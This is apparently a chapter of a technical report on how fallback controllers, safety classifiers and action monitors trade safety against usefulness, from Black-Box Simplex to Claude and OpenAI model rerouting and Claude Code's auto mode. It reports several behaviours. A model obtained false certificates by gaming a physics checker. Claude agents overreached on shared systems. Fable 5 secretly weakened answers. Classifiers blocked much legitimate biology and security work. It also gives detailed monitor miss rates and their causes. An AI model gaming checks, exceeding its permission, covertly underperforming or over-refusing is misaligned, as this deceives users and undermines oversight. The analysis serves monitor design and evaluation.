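Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to trust the fallback controller at all. Their system checks each of its plans instead, much as a rollout filter does for a learning agent. At every step:

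1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that begins with that command and then leads to safety, for example by pulling over and stopping.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan would keep the system safe for good, the module stores it and carries out its first command.
4. If not, the module discards the new plan and carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

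The system starts with a plan known to be safe. At each step, it either adopts a new plan that has passed the check or continues with the old one, which it also does if a check takes too long. The rest of a safe plan is still safe, so the system always has a safe plan, even if both controllers are faulty.

This proof requires a safe initial plan and a decision module that never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected every plan would qualify, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the untrusted controller stays in charge throughout if three conditions hold: the system could always recover from that controller's commands, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. The backup's skill therefore affects how much freedom the untrusted controller has, but not whether the system is safe.

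In one test, simulated F-16s started in a circle and flew across it towards each other. The backup was a set of neural networks, compressed from an existing collision-avoidance system that researchers had mostly analysed with two aircraft. In the initial safe plan, every aircraft flew in circles. The decision module required them to stay 1,500 feet apart.

| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the neural networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
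|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

Black-Box Simplex's checks kept aircraft from coming dangerously close to each other in the groups of three and 15. With four aircraft, the networks were safe without the checks but forced the planes into much wider detours than necessary. The checks let them fly closer to their intended routes.

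The other test used robots crossing a circle. Mehmood and colleagues weakened both controllers by cutting their calculations short. In a run with seven robots, the backup produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The module rejected it, and the robots followed the stored plan to safety. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected ten plans, but every robot reached its target without a collision.

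These were individual simulations that assumed an accurate model of how the aircraft or robots move. Jäger and colleagues' real robot shows what can happen when the model is slightly wrong. Checking also has to be fast. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, while the system made a decision every two seconds. A late check would not cause a collision, but the aircraft would keep following an old plan. Running the simulations in parallel would reduce the delay.

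### Checkers that can be fooled

A checker can also calculate correctly and still certify the wrong thing. Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, studied this problem in a system where a language model proposes a design and an ordinary physics program determines whether it works. The tasks came from five fields, including drone rotors, electrical filters and drug formulation. Fifty of the goals were achievable and 25 were physically impossible.

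In one impossible goal, two orbiting objects have masses fixed at 36 and 29 times the Sun's, and the model must confirm that their chirp mass, a quantity calculated from both masses, is 50. The correct value is 28.1. If the checker lets the model enter the masses, the model can enter a different pair whose chirp mass is 50, and the checker will certify the calculation because it is correct for those masses.

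On three goals of this kind, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained false certificates in 19 of 45 trials. Vyas and Stoev prevented this by having the checker read the fixed masses from the goal and calculate the result itself. In 80 trials with checkers of this design, neither Gemini nor another model, Llama 3.3 70B, obtained a false certificate.

The better model still produced more useful work. With the physics program checking designs and reporting errors, Gemini completed 44 of the 50 achievable goals and Llama 3.3 70B completed 33. Gemini completed 26 when it worked alone. Results from a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, show that a weak model can be harmless but useless. It obtained no false certificates on the 25 impossible goals, but only because it never reached a verdict. Vyas and Stoev tested it only with the checker that could be fooled, so this result is not evidence for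 the safer design.

A fallback with a sound checker could therefore be as capable as its designers liked. But the tasks that are easiest to check may be ones that a simple program could do anyway. A basic solver without a language model got all 14 test problems right for the chirp masses and one type of electrical filter. The certificates are also only as reliable as the program's equations, and a drug formulation that satisfies those equations may still fail in the laboratory. Vyas and Stoev make no claim about real-time control, where a system that gets no verdict must still act. Black-Box Simplex uses its stored plan in that situation.

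### What the checker can see

For a robot that relies on a camera, even the facts used in the check may be wrong. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball that a planner steers through a maze. A block sits in a different place each time and is visible only in the camera images. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

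The filter works from a latent, a short list of numbers that a neural network produces by compressing the images. The researchers kept the planner and the brake the same and compared three latents. One came from the planner's own world model, which had learned to predict what happens next. Another came from the same kind of model with safety labels added to its training. The last came from a separate network trained only on safety labels.

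They set each filter to the same miss rate of about 2%. To do this, they ranked 598 actions known to be hazardous by the filter's risk score and put the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. If new hazards resemble these, the filter will let through no more than about 2% of them.

| Latent | False alarm rate | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 72% | 48% |
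| Planner's own | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Planner's, with safety labels | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety network | 16% | 72% | 7% |

The separate network halved the false alarm rate and let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter, but runs with this network had slightly more collisions than runs with the other two filters. The brake was no more competent than before, so in this maze what the monitor could detect determined how much of the planner's ability was usable.

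The planner's own latent contained almost no trace of the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter gave the same result for both scenes in every pair. It also let through 15% of the hazards that the block caused, even though its overall miss rate was within the 2% target. So a filter can meet a guarantee on its average miss rate and still have a high miss rate for one kind of hazard.

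Of these methods, only choosing among verified fallbacks extends the limit without requiring the operator to trust a new kind of component, and the gain was modest for the delivery robot. Black-Box Simplex and output checkers can extend the limit further, but the operator must then trust the checker and its picture of the world. This is worthwhile when the checker is easier to verify than the fallback, as it is for the chirp masses. The benefit is less clear for a camera-based robot, whose checker may itself be a neural network.

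Black-Box Simplex could simulate each of the racing controller's drifts before letting an untrusted driver depend on it, so the controller's skill might give the driver more freedom. But this check would be hard because it needs an accurate model of sliding tyres. Ilie and colleagues had to estimate 29 properties of their small car from driving data, and they say this narrowed the gap between the simulator and the real car but did not close it.

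## What is lost when a weaker language model takes over?

Companies trust a weaker language model as a fallback because it lacks the stronger model's dangerous abilities. Users may hardly notice the switch when they ask everyday questions, but those who needed the withheld ability can lose most of the benefit of the stronger model.

### How Claude Fable hands over a request

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers passed requests to Opus 4.8 in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. The current Fable models also hand over a narrow set of requests about building frontier language models.

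Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can trigger a switch to the Opus model, because the classifiers check everything Fable reads, including attached files and web pages. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back, and even then the flagged request is still in the conversation and may set off the classifiers again. After one false alarm, the weaker model may therefore answer many requests that Fable would have handled. In a program that runs several agents, however, only the agent with the blocked request moves to the weaker model, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*.

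Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company later rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from and retrained it.

The table shows how the safeguards changed. The July entry comes from *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the September entry from *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios), and the November entry from *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

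| 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 launched | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| July | Fable 5 returned after US export controls, with a new classifier | Blocks the evasion technique behind the controls in over 99% of cases |
| August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 launched | 85% fewer biology interventions; roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users |
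| November | Fable 5.2 launched | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 (cybersecurity down 60%, biology down 40%) |

The September figure for biology may just repeat the August change. If so, the cuts together would leave about 9% of the original biology fallbacks and 16% of the cybersecurity ones, which would put the overall fallback rate below 1% of sessions. This is a rough guess, because Anthropic measured the changes in different ways and the July classifier may have raised the rate before it fell.

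The November figures also suggest that most of the remaining fallbacks are in cybersecurity. The overall drop of 55% is closer to the 60% drop for cybersecurity than to the 40% drop for biology. If other subjects were negligible, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have concerned cybersecurity.

### From rerouting to extra checks at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried a similar arrangement in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI routed some high-risk cybersecurity traffic to a less capable model. The card does not name this fallback, but it compares GPT-5.3-Codex with two earlier models, both versions of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, while the GPT-5.2 models succeeded in 47% and 53%. On a simpler test of finding flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored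 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. If the fallback was one of the GPT-5.2 models, switching to it would have reduced performance much more on long, complicated jobs than on simple ones.

OpenAI set its monitor to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, even if that meant blocking low-risk work. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 78% of the user prompts it should have flagged, but only 37% of its flags were correct. For the model's responses, it caught 89%, and 24% of its flags were correct. These figures don't give the false alarm rate in ordinary use, where the mix of requests is different.

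OpenAI says that a later model, GPT-5.6, no longer switches models automatically. Instead, the user waits while an automated system runs a further check. If the response is safe, GPT-5.6 delivers it. Otherwise, the user sees a notice that the content can't be shown. The user may also be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model.

If a harmless request passes the further check, the stronger model still answers it, only later. However, an account with many recent cybersecurity or biology requests may have every request checked, including unrelated ones, so a security worker could wait longer for help with an ordinary spreadsheet.

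OpenAI placed tighter limits on GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as Critical for cybersecurity. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI confined it at launch to defensive tasks such as reviewing code, and blocked it from creating exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November with the same rating. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the next day, still lists blocking among the company's safeguards.

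### Estimating the average loss

A simple estimate of the lost value is the fallback rate multiplied by the performance gap between the two models. This shortens the earlier formula by leaving out losses from switching and treating every fallback as a false alarm.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of useful work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in Fable's place, and the combined score was 64.9. *Behold Mythos!*, another article in the newsletter, puts Fable four points ahead of Opus 4.8. That lead came only from the 92% of tasks Fable answered itself, so its lead on those must have averaged about 4.3 points. If Fable would have led by as much on the rest, the fallback lowered the score by 0.08 × 4.3, or about a third of a point.

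The loss is smaller still at the launch rate. Even if Opus had handled the whole of every affected session, the loss would be about 0.2 points (5% of 4.3 points).

Both estimates are probably too low, because the stronger model's lead tends to be largest in the subjects that the classifiers screen. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards removed. The Decoder reports that it scored 78% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, while Opus 4.8 scored 40%. If the gap were 38 points on the 8% of tasks that were diverted, the loss would be about three points, which is most of Fable's lead. The true loss on the Intelligence Index is probably between the two estimates and three points, since most of its fallbacks were on science questions.

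The loss was also larger on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, but the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. Some of this difference may be because the two groups contained different tasks. The evaluators found that the safeguards had flagged about 35% of the tasks, many times the rate Anthropic reported for ordinary sessions.

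### Who bears the loss

An average over all users doesn't show how unevenly the loss is distributed. Suppose 5% of requests come from security specialists and the rest from general users, and all of the requests are harmless. The classifiers divert 80% of the specialists' requests and 1% of everyone else's to the weaker model, which scores 38 points lower on the specialists' work and four points lower on other work.

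| | General users | Security specialists | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Fallback rate | 1% | 80% | About 5% |
| Gap between the models | 4 points | 38 points | – |
| Average loss | 0.04 points | 30 points | 1.6 points |

Multiplying the overall fallback rate by the four-point gap would give a loss of 0.2 points, an eighth of the true average. This estimate is too low because the users whom the classifiers divert most often also lose the most each time. Even the true average is far smaller than a specialist's loss of 30 points.

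These diversion rates are invented, but real rates can be just as uneven. Vals AI, another testing firm, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity work even with the current models, and does not recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

Biology research is hard to screen accurately because beneficial and harmful work can look alike. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Similarly, to make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against.

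Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only when the request is outside the subjects the classifier is meant to cover. A virologist's legitimate question is within those subjects, so blocking it counts as correct. Under the definition used for the navigation app, the same block is a false alarm, because answering the question would have been harmless. Anthropic could therefore eliminate every false positive by its own definition and still divert most of a virologist's work.

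The August change mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as patients trying to understand test results. Opus 5, by then the fallback for biology, could probably answer many of these questions about as well as Fable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, where the stronger model would have helped more, still went to Opus 5. So although biology fallbacks fell by 85%, the value lost to them probably fell by less.

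The loss may also drive customers away. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Other users may choose a weaker model from the start. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 addressed many complaints about Fable 5, including its frequent fallbacks on harmless science questions.

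### A weaker answer or no answer

Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included Opus 4.8's answers to the blocked questions and one that counted every blocked question as a failure. We can use them to compare a fallback with a refusal.

| | With answers from Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 points |
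| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 points |

On the science test, Opus 4.8 recovered almost 38 points that Fable would have lost through refusals. No model can score above 100%, so the fallback can have lowered Fable's score by at most about seven points, while refusals could have lowered it by up to 44. The overall index barely reflects this benefit because few of its questions were blocked.

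This is good evidence that a competent fallback makes false alarms much less harmful, at least on exam questions. Opus 4.8 was already strong on this kind of question, so there was little room for Fable to do better. A research project has no such limit on how much better a model can do. Anthropic found that its scientists, in blind comparisons, preferred Mythos 5's ideas in molecular biology to those of Opus models about 80% of the time.

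A fallback can also use what the stronger model has already produced. When a classifier blocks Fable partway through an answer, Anthropic's service for developers can keep the text written so far and have Opus continue from it. Research on AI control studies how to use models that may be working against their operators. It has found that a weaker trusted model can make a stronger model's suspicious work safer by editing it, and that the edited work keeps more of the stronger model's quality than if the weaker model had done the whole job.

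Some users may still prefer a refusal to having a weaker model continue a difficult job. They can turn off automatic switching, and the conversation then pauses instead. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get refusals by default. Bricken and colleagues warn that developers must request the fallback in every call, and that features such as retry buttons can easily leave the request out. The software then never calls the fallback, so the fallback's competence makes no difference.

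The weaker answer is also cheaper. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the standard version of Opus 4.8 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), and Anthropic charges the Opus rate for a fallback answer. The lower price offsets part of the loss for a user who would have been satisfied with either model.

### The dispute over hidden limits

Anthropic originally treated advanced AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, differently from other subjects. When Fable 5 detected requests about it, the model gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

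The limit drew strong criticism within hours, including from AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He said this would concentrate power without stopping the research.

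Anthropic argued that the restriction avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. It later apologised and made the safeguard visible, and these requests now go openly to Opus 5. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

A hidden limit does more damage than its tiny share of traffic would suggest. A user who knows that a weaker model has answered can check the work more carefully, rephrase the request or try another company's model. If the answer was weakened secretly, the user may blame the idea being tested instead of the model. Users who know this could happen also have reason to doubt answers that nobody has weakened, since they can't tell the difference.

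### Why evaluators could not measure Fable 5

Visible switches caused problems for independent testers too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded switches in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. They also had to decide whether to measure Fable alone or the combination of Fable and the fallback model that customers received.

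On Agents' Last Exam, for instance, the combination passed 22.0% of tasks, compared with 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap was smaller on the tasks that Fable handled alone, where Fable passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. Neither comparison shows what Fable could have done on the diverted tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required users to let it keep their data for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions.

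Anthropic can also retune the classifiers at any time, so an old score may no longer reflect what users get. The tests of Fable 5 discussed here took place before the company temporarily withdrew the model in June. The fallback rates they measured are therefore probably higher than Fable 5.2's.

A developer can help evaluators by giving them the same model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI did this for SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that one early version rarely refused a set of risky requests when its external classifiers were switched off, while every version with full safeguards refused them all. Testing only the versions with full safeguards would have missed this weakness. OpenAI later supplied an updated version that refused the requests without the classifiers. Evaluators could also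 use this approach to measure lost value by giving each version a large set of legitimate research tasks.

### A fallback with a ceiling

In the braking example, a stronger fallback gave the untrusted controller more freedom. But if a language model as skilled as Fable took over risky requests, a hostile user would get just as much help from it as from Fable. The formula for the system's value assumed that the fallback never causes the harm in question. For a language model, that assumption becomes less safe as the fallback gets better at the dangerous subject.

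Anthropic can still improve a fallback as long as it stays below the level the company considers dangerous. For example, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for biology requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8, but less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to significant risk.

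The newer Opus 5.5 exceeds the limit. Its biology skills improved enough that Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable's, so it needs a fallback of its own:

| Model the user chose | Dual-use biology | Offensive cybersecurity | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | No switch | Opus 4.8 | No switch |

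The best available fallback depends on the subject. Opus 5 can take over a biology request, but its own classifiers may pass a cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8.

If the limit on the fallback's ability stays fixed while the leading model improves, each false alarm in that subject causes a greater loss. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a small group in April, scored 69% on ExploitBench, 29 points above Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 widened the gap to 38 points two months later. A company could narrow the gap by allowing a better fallback, but it would need a reason to think the extra ability was no longer dangerous, such as improved defences.

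The limit also makes it harder to choose how strict the monitor should be. In the example with two monitors, the strict one was worth its extra false alarms only when the fallback was good. In cybersecurity and biology, a miss could be catastrophic, which calls for a strict monitor, but the fallback is deliberately poor at the advanced work that such a monitor will often block.

### Trusted access

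Companies can avoid much of this loss by checking who the user is. The same request is less likely to be harmful if it comes from a hospital laboratory that the company has vetted than from an anonymous account, so the company can let the stronger model answer the laboratory. This doesn't require a more accurate classifier or a more capable fallback.

Anthropic sells the same model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Anthropic can lift the safeguards for one subject and leave the others in place. Its early plans for biologists, for example, removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept those for cybersecurity.

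Access can also depend on the task. Pogorelec reports that business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. These customers get the stronger model's help with defensive work without unrestricted access to it.

OpenAI began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex. Logged-in users could try the advanced abilities by default, but those who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity to keep them. OpenAI still monitored verified users, who could lose access. For Astra, OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first, and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for the life sciences, also lists a section on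 trust-based access in its contents.

OpenAI acknowledges that a malicious user might pass vetting and gain trusted access. Such a user would then face fewer safeguards than an ordinary customer. Vetting may also exclude legitimate users. Anthropic's life sciences programme, for example, is for organisations, so a capable biologist working alone may still have to rely on the weaker model.

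## How accurate must the monitor be?

A competent fallback is wasted if the monitor calls it at the wrong times. In the example with two monitors, the system was worth 0.960 per task with the strict monitor and the good fallback (t = 0.9). A monitor that blocked 30% of all actions at random would raise as many false alarms as the strict one but let 70% of the harmful actions through. The system would then be worth 0.269 per task, compared with 0.900 for using the fallback alone.

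The same problem affects any monitor that blocks harmful and harmless actions equally often. If it blocks a share x of each, the earlier formula becomes

V = (1 − x)[(1 − q)u − qH] + x(t − c)

V is now a weighted average of the untrusted model's value with no monitor (the part in square brackets) and t − c, so it can't exceed the higher of the two.

A better fallback also raises the standard the monitor has to meet. Suppose the false alarm rate is 30% and handovers carry no penalty. With the poor fallback (t = 0.6), the untrusted model is worth keeping as long as the monitor misses less than about 28% of harmful actions. With the good fallback, the limit is about 7%.

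### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic has published error rates for the monitor in Claude Code, which writes and runs software on a user's computer. Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow them instead (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). New sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans began using auto mode by default in August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

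The classifier's main job is to stop the agent from doing more than the user wanted. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of a project). The agent tries to delete branches on a shared server, but the user may have meant only local copies.

Each action goes through up to four steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, skip the check. So do specific kinds of action that the user has allowed in advance.
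2. Edits to files inside the project also skip it, because the user can review them through version control, which records every change.
3. All other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and web requests. Its first stage gives a yes-or-no answer without any reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage examines the same material, reasons about it step by step and makes the final decision.

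Many harmless actions never reach the classifier. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026), a dataset of 4,000 harmless actions from real Claude Code sessions, found that auto mode's rules would send only 2,110 of them to the classifier. The false alarm rate per checked action is therefore nearly twice the rate across all actions, at least for the 61 heavy users in this dataset.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic also found that adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. Leaving out the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

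### What the second stage changes

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere. An employee had refused each of the 52 overreaching actions, or someone had flagged it later.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
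| False alarm rate, real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate, real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate, synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the miss rate on both sets of harmful actions. It can only clear actions the first stage flagged, so it can never catch something the first stage missed.

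In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version that fixed this without making the classifier worse overall.

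The 17% is a rough estimate. It corresponds to about nine misses out of 52, and a sample that small is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so the current rates may differ.

The number of false alarms also depends on how rare harmful actions are. If 1 in 1,000 checked actions is harmful, the first stage alone would raise about 85 false alarms per 1,000 actions, and the full pipeline about 4. The table shows the results for 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful.

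| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | About 8,490 | About 400 |
| Harmful actions caught | 93 | 83 |
| Harmful actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |

Even with both stages, about five in six blocks would be mistakes, although the classifier wrongly blocks only 1 harmless action in 250. This is because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones.

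In this example, the second stage prevents about 8,090 false alarms and lets through about 10 more harmful actions. It is therefore worth having if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold would be about 77 if 1 action in 100 were harmful and about 7,800 if 1 in 10,000 were, so an operator can't tell which setting is better from the error rates alone.

### What a false alarm costs

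When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the job. The untrusted model then tries again under the same monitor, instead of a weaker model taking over, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, so the final fallback is a person. If Claude Code is running as a background job with nobody to ask, it stops instead. A few false alarms in a row can therefore end a long task.

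If a retry takes 15 seconds, 780 false alarms take a little over three hours of the agent's time. The first stage alone would be the better choice if a typical miss did more damage than losing that time. If each false alarm instead took two minutes of a person's time, all 780 would take 26 hours.

False alarms normally lead only to a retry, but if there are too many, the user has to step in. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. Three false alarms in a row would be very rare at the lower rate if they were independent, but they may not be, because a retry often resembles the action that the classifier has just blocked.

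A low false alarm rate per action can still affect many sessions. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of one software company's sessions included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. If the company's sessions were about that long, false alarms alone would produce the same figure. Vorwerck also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which suggests that most blocks do not stop the work.

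### When the user's instructions are unclear

Independent tests have found much higher miss rates when the user's request is unclear about what the agent may change. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague maintenance tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. In each task, the items the agent was allowed to change sat next to similar ones it had to leave alone, such as those belonging to a colleague.

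The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond the permitted items. Some of the actions it let through were file edits that skip the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would have missed them. For the 160 actions the classifier checked, its miss rate was 70.3% and its false alarm rate was 31.9%.

The classifier therefore blocked about 30% of the harmful actions it checked and 32% of the harmless ones. On these tasks it did no better than the monitor that blocks 30% of actions at random. With auto mode, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely with no monitor.

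The classifier was stricter when the task involved systems in live use or shared with other people. Its miss rate for all actions fell from 88.1% on low-risk tasks to 74.7% on these, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Blocking more actions in a dangerous setting is sensible, but the classifier blocked a lot of permitted work and still let most of the harmful actions through.

Ji and colleagues say that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to test the boundary of what the user had allowed, while Anthropic used accidents from ordinary work. A miss rate depends heavily on the cases in the test, so an operator whose staff often give vague instructions about shared systems should not rely on the lower figure.

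Later work helps explain the failures. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two similar products, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The monitors missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared nowhere in the user's request or in the results of earlier commands. For example, the answer key might allow the agent to delete only the user's own files, though the user had never stated that limit.

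The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying which items the agent could change, and had the monitors judge the same actions again:

| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False alarm rate, original request | False alarm rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

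Both kinds of error fell, whereas auto mode's second stage had reduced one by increasing the other. The monitors had not changed. Claude Code's miss rate under the original requests is higher here than in the first run because its monitor was inconsistent. Given the same 24 actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Codex's remaining misses had a different cause. Its monitor rates how clearly the user has authorised an action and, separately, how risky the action is. With the limits stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. Simplex also lets doubtful commands through, but it can recover using a verified fallback, while Codex's monitor relied on a language model's assessment.

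Stating the limits helped the untrusted model even more than the monitor. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 attempts. These are best-case results, because the researchers took the sentences from the answer key. A real user might leave something out, and Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete instructions.

### Letting the monitor see what a command does

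A monitor with clear instructions must also be able to tell what an action will do. The same command to rebuild a project may delete only temporary files in one folder but source code in another, depending on the scripts it runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a monitor called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the system, without internet access. A language model, the approver, then reads a short report of what happened. If it approves, the system keeps the result; otherwise, it returns to a snapshot taken before the command ran.

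The test used 102 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair had the same request and command, but the command did damage in only one.

| Approver and its information | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Main approver, conversation and command only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Main approver, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Main approver, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
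| Weaker approver, conversation and command only | 25.5% | 53.9% |
| Weaker approver, with observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but only observation removed the false alarms. A prediction left the approver unsure, so it blocked many harmless commands as well. Checking added little time. The approver took about three seconds per command with or without the report, and running the command in isolation added about half a second if the approver allowed it.

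The monitor can wait for the command's result because its fallback, the snapshot, can undo everything the command did inside the isolated copy. Auto GCAS can similarly wait until the last moment if its pull-up is strong enough. A snapshot can't undo a message that has already left the computer, so Caper cuts off the internet during the trial run.

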